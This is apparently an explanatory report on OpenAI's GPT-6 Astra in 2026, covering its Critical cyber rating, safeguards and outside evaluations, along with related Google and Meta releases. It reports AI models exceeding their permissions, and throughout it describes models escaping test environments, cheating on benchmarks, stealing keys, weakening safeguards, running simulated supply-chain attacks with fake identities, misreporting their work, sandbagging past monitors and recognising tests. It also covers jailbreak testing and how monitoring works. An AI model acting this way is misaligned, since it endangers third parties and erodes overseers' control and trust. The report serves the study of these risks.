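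The pause in the largest run probably did little to delay the public version of Astra. OpenAI described the larger runs it had held back as training for future versions, and it restarted the large run only six days before the release. The restrictions on Astra itself and the additional safety work are more likely to have delayed it. OpenAI released the model 27 days after its first statement, but it had not announced a release date beforehand, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the delay was.

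The new security rules also came in two steps. OpenAI first concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous, and some training and testing with tools went unmonitored. After the break-in, it separated its research systems more strictly from the internet and from one another. It also began to require monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

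After August 7, OpenAI extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, including everyday use by employees. It applied its strictest security rules to Astra and to all other cyber-related work, and moved safety and alignment projects to the new systems first. It also encrypted saved copies of Astra and limited who could use them. OpenAI says in the system card that new Astra models had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before staff could use them widely as coding agents.

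OpenAI wrote that these changes came at "great cost", but the only figure it gave for that cost was an estimate that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power of the monitored work. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Their estimate leaves out the delayed research, which may have cost much more.

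Techlusive's *Why OpenAI paused work on Astra AI model after internal cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Ladish, who heads Palisade Research, criticized OpenAI in The Wall Street Journal for not pausing Astra sooner after the break-in. At the time, OpenAI had not yet disclosed the two-week pause, which included some of Astra's training. That weakens his criticism, though other work on Astra evidently continued until August 7 under rules that OpenAI then found inadequate.

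The case that OpenAI should have acted before the break-in is stronger. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. One team had seen an agent use the message board and reach the internet in late May. The leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 did not understand the significance of this, and OpenAI restarted the evaluations a few days later. A pause at that point might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

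### What the benchmarks add

On September 1, OpenAI announced that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. It published some of its evidence that day and more in the system card two days later.

The perfect score on ExploitBench is the least useful of these results. Contamination is suspected, and the scoring was also generous. Astra had five attempts at each flaw and received full marks if at least one attempt ran the attacker's code, the most serious outcome. A model that succeeded once in five attempts at every flaw would score 100%, the same as a model that never failed. The result shows that Astra can turn known flaws into exploits, but not how reliably it does so.

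OpenAI rebuilt the test with 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, which largely removes the problem of contamination. Astra still ran the attacker's code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. OpenAI ran the test with the permissions it gives approved defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme, so the result does not measure what an ordinary customer can do with the model.

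The two zero-days that Astra found during the test matter more for the Critical threshold than its score. OpenAI had supplied known flaws for the model to exploit, and Astra also found others it could use. But all the flaws in the test affect the same browser component, so even a very good result is weak evidence about other kinds of software.

SRE-Bench, one of two further tests that cover a wider range, requires a model to work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. OpenAI reports that, with four attempts at each of 262 challenges, Astra solved 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%. The programs were private, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. However, OpenAI derived the challenges from only 19 programs, so the results are weaker evidence than 262 independent challenges would provide. Attackers often need this reverse-engineering skill, but a model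 can have it and still be unable to carry out an attack.

OpenAI's Sandbox Bench is closer to the definition of Critical. It contains 22 pieces of software similar to some that OpenAI uses to isolate its models or process files. All but one of the flaws in the test were zero-days, meaning that the software's maintainers did not know about them when OpenAI built the test. Astra broke into 10 of the 22 targets, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one. At least nine of Astra's successes therefore probably involved zero-days.

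These targets were not fully hardened. OpenAI uses such software as an outer layer with stronger barriers behind it, so a success in the test would not by itself let a model escape. The result is still worrying for a company whose models had just escaped, because an attacker who gets through the outer layer can start looking for weaknesses in the next one.

OpenAI also tested Astra on a newer version of ExploitGym, the benchmark its models had tried to cheat on in July. The newer version keeps the test environment offline throughout. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, particularly when both were limited to few tokens. The test counts a success only if the model exploits the flaw it was given, so Astra could not get credit for recalling a different one, as it had in ExploitBench.

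### The attacks on a browser and an operating system

OpenAI's best evidence comes from long attacks on real products. Its experts gave Astra a goal, the software's source code, ordinary research tools and web access, and Astra could divide the work among up to 64 subagents. The experts could not suggest ideas or tell the model which part of the software to examine. People who use AI to look for flaws normally do both, and also stop the model from pursuing hopeless approaches.

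Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser after 29 hours. When the experts asked it to adapt the attack to the better-protected official release, it succeeded in another 12 hours. It found several previously unknown flaws along the way. The finished attack got past the barrier that separates the browser from the rest of the computer and ran commands on the machine.

In the other reported run, Astra found several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and gained full control of it within 12 hours. It started with the rights of an ordinary user, so a real attacker would first need some access to the machine. OpenAI wrote on September 1 that Astra had combined several flaws in the attack, but wrote in the system card that one had been enough.

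These runs show that Astra can do the whole job, from finding an unknown flaw to using it against well-defended software, with almost no human help. Contamination is not a plausible explanation, because the flaws were not public. It is harder to tell how often Astra would succeed, because OpenAI wrote that its experts had supervised "several" such evaluations but described only two. Astra succeeded every time if those were the only targets, but if there were ten and it failed on the other eight, an attacker should expect to need considerably more attempts.

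OpenAI also did not publish what the attacks cost. If all 64 subagents had run throughout the first 29 hours, the total would be 1,856 subagent-hours. A criminal group might be able to pay for that much computing, but the price would affect how many people could repeat the attack.

OpenAI withheld the names of the products and the details of the attacks because some systems might remain unprotected. This is a good reason, since publishing the details could have caused the harm that OpenAI was trying to prevent. But without them, outsiders cannot yet check the claim that both products were fully hardened, and much of the Critical rating depends on that claim.

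### Whether Irregular's results contradict the Critical rating

Irregular, the outside security company, got a less alarming result on the same question. On FrontierCyber, its test with real software and hardware, Astra solved 38% of the challenges (86 of 226) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 15% (34). Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One flaw in a widely used database system would have let someone without an account read and change its data. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

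Seven failures are weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. If the challenges were equally hard and independent, a model with a 35% chance of solving each one would fail all seven about 5% of the time. Irregular tested Astra without access to the public internet, while OpenAI's experts gave it web access. Differences in computing budgets, working time or choice of targets could also have affected the results.

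OpenAI's experiments give another reason to interpret Astra's failures cautiously. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate mistakes on one set of questions, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect such behaviour if Astra tried it. This does not show that Astra held back in Irregular's test, where nobody had told it to.

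In Irregular's other tests, Astra solved nine of ten long, multi-stage challenges in CyScenarioBench at least once. Its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none of the challenges in Irregular's February test. On a set of shorter tasks, Astra succeeded every time at finding flaws and attacking simulated networks, but only 52% of the time at evading detection. A model that often sets off alarms is less dangerous to an organization whose staff can respond to them.

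OpenAI's definition offers two ways for a model to reach Critical. The published evidence supports some parts of the first, which concerns zero-days, better than others:

| Part of the condition | Best evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Working zero-day exploits | Attacks on a browser and an operating system, checked by OpenAI's experts | Outsiders cannot yet examine the attacks |
| Many systems | Zero-days in browsers, phones, databases and other software | Most of these targets were not fully hardened |
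| Hardened, critical systems | The same browser and operating system | Irregular saw no success against such targets |
| No human intervention | The experts provided a goal but no ideas | They asked Astra to adapt its first browser attack |

Irregular's results are therefore consistent with OpenAI's claim that Astra can break into hardened systems, because one verified success is enough to establish that. But they make it less certain that Astra can break into many such systems. OpenAI reported only two successes against targets it called hardened.

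Astra may also meet the alternative condition, which concerns new kinds of attack that a model carries out when given only a broad goal. The browser attack arguably qualifies, since Astra took control of the computer after a single instruction. A stricter reader could object that this was only one exploit, and that attacking an organization also involves moving through its network and avoiding its defenders. OpenAI did not say which of the two conditions it thought Astra had met, though its summary of the rating closely resembles the first.

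The rating is a reasonable judgement rather than a measurement. OpenAI would have struggled to argue that a model with these successes was still safely below Critical, and waiting for more successes would have meant running more dangerous tests. If the rating was too high, the main consequences would have been extra safeguards for the company and a more restricted product for its customers.

### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

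On August 7, OpenAI had to show only that its results were too strong to rule out Critical capability, but its September 1 statement required positive evidence of that capability. For this, OpenAI cited working attacks that its experts had checked. It said it had gathered more evidence and run additional evaluations between the two statements.

It did not say which results were new. The rebuilt benchmark contains flaws disclosed as late as August, so OpenAI is very unlikely to have finished it by August 7. The browser and operating system runs could have happened before or after that date, because no part lasted much more than a day. The "expert assessments" that OpenAI mentioned in August may have included early results from these runs or may have been something else.

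Part of the new evidence could also reflect a more capable model rather than better testing. OpenAI allowed some of Astra's training to continue in August under the new security rules, and it has not said whether its experts tested the same version before each statement.

OpenAI has also not explained how high a score would have been enough. In the system card, it lists the biology test scores that it treats as signs of High or Critical capability, but it gives no such cut-offs for the cyber tests. Outsiders can see that Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but they cannot tell whether OpenAI had set cut-offs in advance or, if it had, which results passed them.

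OpenAI's caution in August is hard to judge without the dates of the two runs. If Astra had not broken into the browser or the operating system by August 7, "cannot rule out" described the evidence accurately, and OpenAI restricted work on the model before it had proof. If Astra had already done so, OpenAI had strong evidence of Critical capability but spent more than three weeks using a milder description, which did not trigger the halt in its policy. OpenAI could publish the dates without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

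## Astra in September 2026: release with the strongest cyber functions restricted

To release Astra after rating it Critical, OpenAI had to argue that safeguards would stop attackers from using the model's abilities and stop the model from attacking anyone on its own. It could no longer argue that Astra was too weak to do severe harm. OpenAI made its case for the safeguards in an internal Safeguards Report. After the Safety Advisory Group gave its recommendation, the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient, and OpenAI released Astra on September 3. The system card summarizes the report but leaves out details that might help an attacker.

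### Three disasters and two ways they could happen

OpenAI planned for three catastrophes. In the first, someone uses Astra to build an exploit that spreads by itself from machine to machine across a widely used system. In the second, an attacker disrupts critical infrastructure, such as the computers that control industrial equipment. In the third, a major break-in to the international financial system costs billions of dollars. For each, OpenAI asked how much Astra would reduce the skill, time, money and effort needed for the attack, both for well-funded groups and for small ones.

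OpenAI planned for a loss of a few billion dollars, far below the hundreds of billions in its *Preparedness Framework*'s definition of severe harm.

A malicious user could cause any of the three. Such a user can split the work into harmless-looking requests, so OpenAI assessed the risk of whole operations rather than single answers.

The other risk is that Astra itself takes unauthorized actions that cause harm, which could happen even while OpenAI's staff are training or testing it. OpenAI wrote on September 1 that a model with these abilities needs a very high standard of alignment, backed by safeguards that can quickly detect and contain harmful actions.

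### Protection against malicious users

Astra's first layer of protection is its training to refuse harmful requests. With the other safeguards off, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI used automated attackers that wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier models. However, half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, so Astra had probably learned more than how to recognize one attacker's style.

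A failure rate of 8.5% would be too high if refusals were the only protection. If each prompt independently had an 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent ten would get at least one through about 59% of the time.

The second layer checks conversations as they happen. As with ChatGPT agent, fast classifiers flag material for a second model to check and, if necessary, block. Some of the classifiers now use patterns inside the model instead of its text. In riskier uses, the system can also pause an answer partway through to check for harmful content. Users outside the trusted access programme cannot get help with large-scale searches for vulnerabilities or with combining several exploits, even for legitimate work.

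OpenAI found that the checking model performed about as well for Astra as it had for GPT-5.5, which was much less capable. Because Astra is more dangerous but the checks are no more accurate, OpenAI's case for release depends more on the better refusals and the other layers of protection.

Account controls form a third layer. OpenAI trained Astra to follow stricter limits, which the company switches on for accounts it considers risky. Under these limits, Astra refuses most security work that could serve either attack or defence. OpenAI can also restrict or ban an account, and it has given its monitors more context from risky users' conversations, which makes it harder to hide an attack by splitting it into small pieces.

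OpenAI then tested the whole system by attacking it. Jailbreaks known from earlier models no longer led to a working exploit on ExploitBench. An automated search found new jailbreaks that got the system to help with exploits, and OpenAI added fixes. One part of this search used about as much computing power as a single A100, a common AI chip, provides in 23 years. The search also had access to Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal rules, which real attackers lack.

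Four private companies also tried to jailbreak Astra, and OpenAI let them see which safeguard had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which were that it had to get Astra to do things the rules forbid without making it much worse at building exploits. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had reported 1,375 hours of testing and six universal jailbreaks. Finding none this time suggests that the safeguards improved, but it is hard to tell by how much because OpenAI did not say how long the companies spent.

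### Protection against Astra's own actions

OpenAI relies mainly on training to keep Astra within its task. Its best-known evidence that this works is the test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra never attacked the forbidden systems and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of runs. The system card puts Sol's rate at 55.4%, and at 59.6% in an updated version that OpenAI ran later in September. Astra solved only 1.3% of the tasks honestly, so in nearly every run it failed rather than cheat. OpenAI had not trained Astra on this kind of trap, but had penalized it for cheating in other tasks.

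Astra also misbehaved in other tests, though less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. When a system in a simulated workplace denied it access or warned it against continuing, Astra tried to get around the restriction in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. OpenAI also took 54,218 tasks from its employees' past use of coding agents and had each model continue them in a simulation. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of Sol's. In one of Astra's flagged continuations, it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it changed a safeguard so that it could deploy unreviewed code.

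At that rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 serious flags. Customers' tasks differ from those of OpenAI's employees, so the real figure could be higher or lower. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an analysis by the software security company Socket, accepts that Astra behaved better in the tested settings but does not accept that it will reliably stay within its task in all others.

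Because training can fail, a monitor also reads Astra's reasoning and actions while it works for customers, and can pause or end a task. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this monitoring covers all outside use of Astra with tools. The system card makes an exception for one of the interfaces that connect customers' software to the model. Through another interface, the monitor can check some requests and raise an alert but cannot pause the work. The monitor also runs alongside Astra instead of approving each step, so Astra may do harm before the monitor intervenes. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's does, which makes monitoring less dependable.

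### The UK institute's simulated supply-chain attacks

AISI examined Astra before its release and found that the model took unauthorized actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, which seems to contradict OpenAI's conclusion.

In AISI's test, the model faces a difficult cybersecurity challenge that earlier attempts have failed to solve, and internet access appears to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything Astra's tools returned, so it could not reach any real system. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off.

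Astra sometimes responded with a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that others rely on. It invented identities to deceive the software's developers and made useful contributions to win their trust. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) adds that Astra posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

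AISI's results appeared in two places, with very different rates:

| Result for Astra | Where it appeared | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 499 runs (12%) | OpenAI's system card, September 3 | Instructions did not mention internet access |
| 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) | OpenAI's system card, September 3 | Instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly |
| 29.2% of runs | AISI's findings, September 28 | Complete supply-chain attacks |
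| 4 of 49 runs (8%) | AISI's findings, September 28 | Explicit limits, in a subset of the scenarios |

AISI probably used a different or narrower set of runs for the later figure of 29.2%, since 29.2% of 499 runs would be about 146, not 60. A stricter way of counting cannot explain the gap, because complete attacks should be rarer than unauthorized actions in general. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the system card came out, but neither OpenAI nor Help Net Security explains how the two figures are related.

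The same caution applies to the runs with explicit limits. AISI's *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports 4 in 49 for selected scenarios, so a rate higher than 2 in 500 is unsurprising.

These rates don't predict how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary use, because AISI built the scenarios to tempt it. They are more useful for comparing models in the same test, where GPT-5.6 Sol completed an attack in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. The difference between models may partly reflect skill, since a weaker model can try to attack and fail, but AISI also found that Astra took more unauthorized actions overall.

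OpenAI's trap and AISI's simulation tested different kinds of restraint. OpenAI placed two vulnerable services next to an almost impossible task, while AISI gave the model what looked like the open internet. A model could learn to leave test equipment alone without learning that strangers' software is also off limits. If so, Astra's perfect record in OpenAI's test is evidence only that it leaves test equipment alone.

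Astra may also have attacked because it had noticed that the environment was simulated. It often considered this possibility, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that its targets are simulated, the results are much less worrying. But AISI noted that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting against real targets. This happened in one of AISI's own cyber tests, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack and agents took action against real people and organizations.

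Astra often asked for permission before acting, which neither older model did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Such requests make a model easier to control if a person answers them.

In OpenAI's published figures, clear instructions reduced the number of runs with unauthorized actions from 60 to two. A careful customer can lower the risk by stating exactly what Astra may touch, but OpenAI cannot count on every customer to do so, so the classifiers and monitors matter. AISI said that OpenAI's standard safeguards should block this behaviour, but warned that isolation and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

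### What Daybreak Blue users can do

OpenAI's trusted access programme for cybersecurity has a level called Daybreak Blue, which relaxes Astra's limits for approved defenders. The difference is largest for proof-of-concept exploits, which are working demonstrations that an attacker could use a flaw. OpenAI measured how often each model completed such requests:

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
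|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Carry out a simulated attack to test defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Daybreak Blue, both models also completed every task that involved finding, analysing and patching flaws. The programme still doesn't remove all the limits. On a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests, many of them outside the programme's purpose, Astra fully completed only 3.5%.

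Daybreak Blue is as permissive for Astra as for the less dangerous GPT-5.6 Sol. Approved users get about as many exploits from Astra as from Sol, and more help with simulated attacks. The Critical rating therefore changed little about what a trusted user may request. But vetting users now matters more, because a wrongly approved or stolen account gives access to a model much more capable of cyberattacks.

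Organizations can apply for their teams, and individuals can verify their identity and request access. Members who do not turn on additional account security get the standard version. OpenAI is also taking steps to keep out high-risk organizations and people in high-risk places.

Access widened in stages. On September 1, OpenAI planned to offer advanced cyber work only to a small group of testers at first, with Daybreak Blue to follow. The programme launched with a limited set of organizations, which still had to work under the full production safeguards. In the longer term, OpenAI aims to allow more advanced defensive work as it gets better at distinguishing that work from attacks.

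The restriction makes work harder for defenders outside the programme. A small company that wants to know whether a flaw in its website is serious will usually be unable to get the standard version to demonstrate the flaw. OpenAI acknowledged that its launch safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted.

### Whether the release broke the halt clause

The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. When it announced Astra's rating on September 1, it did not mention the halt or an update.

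By the release, OpenAI had published three accounts of its protections that could count as a specification. On August 7, it announced stricter security requirements for Astra and monitoring of all its uses as an agent, including in training and testing. On September 1, it said that safeguards for a Critical model must robustly prevent malicious users from exploiting unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or attacking hardened targets, and must contain dangerous actions that the model takes by itself. Two days later, the system card described the safeguards in detail. Neither September document sets a minimum, such as the share of jailbreaks that a Critical model must refuse.

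The system card still used the 2025 definition of Critical, so the framework had apparently not changed by then. OpenAI does not appear to have published the promised rewrite since then.

OpenAI can defend itself on both points. The halt clause requires a specification, and OpenAI held back its largest training run until new requirements were in force on August 28, four days before it formally rated Astra Critical. A literal reading of the clause would have let it resume development with a written plan, but it also built and tested safeguards and delayed the release. OpenAI expected to make the update, but the framework did not require it before release, and publishing a revised document first would not have made the model safer.

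The same dates also support a case against OpenAI. The company already suspected that the current version of Astra was Critical when it restarted a large training run for future versions, and it made the finding that triggers a halt only after the restart. Smaller-scale work had continued during August. If OpenAI can choose when to make the finding and decide whether its specification is good enough, the clause hardly restrains it. Setting a standard after seeing the test results also makes it easy to choose one that the model meets. OpenAI decided that a refusal rate of 91.5% was part of a sufficient set of safeguards, but nobody outside the company knows what rate would have been too low.

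The case against OpenAI is stronger on the update than on the halt. The company had more than 16 months between publishing the framework and releasing Astra, and it announced the rewrite only when it had a model that might need the missing standard. The halt clause is loose enough that OpenAI can reasonably claim to have followed it, and the August pauses achieved some of the clause's purpose. But that claim depends on accepting the September 1 description as a Critical standard, and the description is so general that very different levels of protection could satisfy it.

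### After the release

An appendix that OpenAI added to the system card on September 29 covers "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. These agents work for long periods, possibly with nobody watching, so their safety depends more than a chatbot's does on the model's restraint and on the monitor.

Two incidents reported since the release do not show that Astra's public safeguards failed. In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for Medicare statistics and opened non-public files. Help Net Security's account does not identify the model or give the date of the break-in. In late November, an AI-assisted attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions disrupted online benefit services for days. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported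 that the government had not yet said who was responsible.

In December, AISI published stronger evidence of what an attacker could do with Astra if the safeguards failed. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route through them. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to get through. AISI gave the models no login details, and their only goal was to gain control of the part of the network that held the company's research.

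Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If Astra's true success rate in this network were below 76%, the chance of it succeeding in all 11 runs would have been less than 5%.

A typical successful run took Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. These costs would deter very few criminals.

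The result supports OpenAI's Critical rating. AISI told Astra what to achieve but not how, and it formed and tested its own ideas and built its own tools. It also moved through a whole network, which the earlier attacks on a browser and an operating system had not required. This comes close to OpenAI's condition about new kinds of attack on hardened targets, but that condition concerns a model given only a broad goal, and AISI gave Astra a narrow one, to recover the scrambled form of one administrator's password.

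AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards and, for technical reasons, some of Windows' protections. No staff or AI system was there to respond to alarms. A mistake in the network's setup let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, or that it could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). He added that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

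OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that predated its November release. The public version has stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests, and users who want wider access must pass extra vetting. AISI plans to test models from both outside and inside the next version of the network, which should show how much the set-up mistake helped the models.

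## GPT-6.1 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse in 2026: other delays and restrictions

On September 28, 2026, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI shelved a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Two days later, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon and offered it only to vetted security experts. Earlier in September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said that the company had delayed Muse for several months. All three companies gave safety as their reason. Google wanted to keep hackers from misusing a very capable model, OpenAI's model did not reliably stay within its instructions, and Meta did not say what the problem was.

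### A model that overstepped and misreported its work

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, where the model would handle complex tasks with less human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained to The Wall Street Journal why the company cancelled the launch. Most of the public information about the tests comes from the Journal's report, but *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites The New York Times as reporting that the model had failed to meet safety standards.

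*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to exceed its permissions without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. Jain said that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the Journal did not identify them. OpenAI does not appear to have published the scores.

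"Deceptive" may suggest more than these accounts support. They describe a model that reported its work inaccurately, not one that pursued a hidden plan. Inaccurate reporting is still a serious fault in an agent that works for hours, because its supervisor may see little except its summary. If the agent switches off a security setting and doesn't mention it, nobody knows to switch it back on.

GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Jain told the Journal that it was hard to keep an agent within its permissions while still letting it push through obstacles. An agent that needs a file it has no permission to open could give up, ask the user for access, or look for another way in. Training that rewards only finished tasks may teach it to do the last of these.

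*OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had slowed work on GPT-6 Astra in August because of what the model might be able to do. The obstacle with GPT-6.1 Astra was the model's behavior, which OpenAI could not fix by vetting customers.

Capability still affects how much harm such behaviour can do. OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, and there is no sign that the newer version was worse at cyberattacks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* compares the decision with AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks. In that test, GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, because it judged the action harmless or because nobody had explicitly forbidden it. These results concern the model that OpenAI released, so they are not evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra, but they make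 OpenAI's standard for release harder to understand. Jain said that the newer model "didn't quite meet the bar", but OpenAI has not published what the bar is, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed a fixed standard or was simply worse than the model customers already had.

OpenAI cancelled the release but kept the underlying model. It planned to investigate the decline and keep refining the model. Digital Trends reported that this work could contribute to later versions of GPT-6. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, but it is unclear whether OpenAI built it from the shelved model or how it performed on the two evaluations.

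Cancelling a public launch also does not protect a company from a model that its staff still use. OpenAI had acted separately against that danger the week before, after an agent in training got through a gap in its network restrictions. The company stopped that training run and temporarily halted all tool use by its most capable models, whether in training, testing or other work.

### Thirteen days for security experts only

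Google's decision to restrict access to Gemini 4 Argon was closer to Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos Preview. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that safely releasing capabilities at Argon's level "requires a phased approach". Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company wanted to prevent hackers from misusing the model and would gather testers' feedback before a wider release. Google also voluntarily gave the US government early access. After ordering Anthropic to suspend access to its models in June, the government had set up a voluntary process for vetting the most powerful models before release.

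Argon's first users came from the Fairwind Program, which TechCentral.ie's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model* describes as a limited-access initiative of Google DeepMind and Google Cloud. The headline of Kovacs (2026), *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, indicates that these users could work without the usual restrictions. Google said that early testers had used Argon to find a flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide, and that other advanced models had missed the flaw, which exposed sensitive personal information.

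In October, Google published a long safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). A passage quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* states that Google "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" several capability thresholds, where "unmitigated" means without safeguards. One is Cyber Uplift Level 1, at which a model could significantly help people who are planning high-impact cyberattacks. The others concern help with biological weapons and the ability to evade human oversight.

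Google's statement is weaker than the one OpenAI made in August, because Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching its cyber level, while OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. The levels also differ, since Google's describes help for human attackers, which is closer to OpenAI's High level than to Critical.

There is good, though partly indirect, evidence that Google restricted Argon mainly because of its cyber capability. Kavukcuoglu's sentence mentions only "frontier capabilities", but Google chose cyber defenders as Argon's first users, and its report names a cyber threshold. Google also gave security experts a version with fewer restrictions, which would have been an odd precaution if the company had mainly feared that Argon would evade oversight.

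Google widened access to Gemini 4 Argon on October 13. According to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, subscribers to two of Google's paid plans could then use the model in the Gemini app and Google Search, and developers could use it through Google's programming tools. Google also extended access to Fairwind. It published a safety post the same day, Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

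The public version of Argon refuses dangerous requests, such as those for exploit code, and has three layers of protection against jailbreaks. The first checks the request and the surrounding conversation. Components inside the model then check for harmful requests that appear innocent, and a monitor follows the model's reasoning and can end the conversation. Google also trained Argon to respect system boundaries, report bad results honestly and stop to ask for human confirmation. OpenAI had found that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short in similar areas.

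According to Thezvi's review, Argon's written reasoning is readable by default. The model can often defeat monitoring of that reasoning when motivated to, but it then performs worse on hard tasks. Argon is also much more aware of being tested than earlier Gemini models, which makes its good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

Two weeks after Argon's wider release, Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, and again gave it first to a select group of security experts. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reports that Google planned to gradually add other trusted partners through Fairwind, which had 650 partners, and promised that developers, businesses and consumers would get the model soon. Google was evidently making it normal to start with defenders when it launched a model with strong cyber skills.

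Scores in the same article make it risky to compare models by their companies' ratings. On ExploitGym, the cyber benchmark that OpenAI's agents had tried to cheat on, Carbon scored 54.8% and GPT-6 Astra 42.4%. Argon and GPT-6 Astra tied at 68% on the security test CWE-bench. OpenAI based its Critical rating mainly on attacks against real, hardened products, so these scores don't show that either Google model would qualify as Critical. But Google's milder wording about Argon is not good evidence that the model is much less dangerous than Astra.

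### What Meta delayed

Zuckerberg disclosed in a post on X on September 15 that Meta had delayed shipping Muse "for several months to focus on safety and security". ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces the post and describes Muse as Meta's advanced AI model. Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad* (2026) describes it as the company's personal AI agent, which seems more likely because much of the post is about which agents people will want to use. If so, Meta may have held back a product rather than the model behind it.

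Zuckerberg did not say when the delay began or ended, and he cited no test result or capability threshold. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* describes an August 5 incident in which a Muse model hacked another company during a cybersecurity test that Irregular ran. Meta blamed a misconfiguration that had given the model internet access. The incident might have given Meta a reason to do more security work, but Zuckerberg did not mention it, and a delay of several months could have started before it. There is too little evidence to count the Muse delay as a response to dangerous cyber capability.

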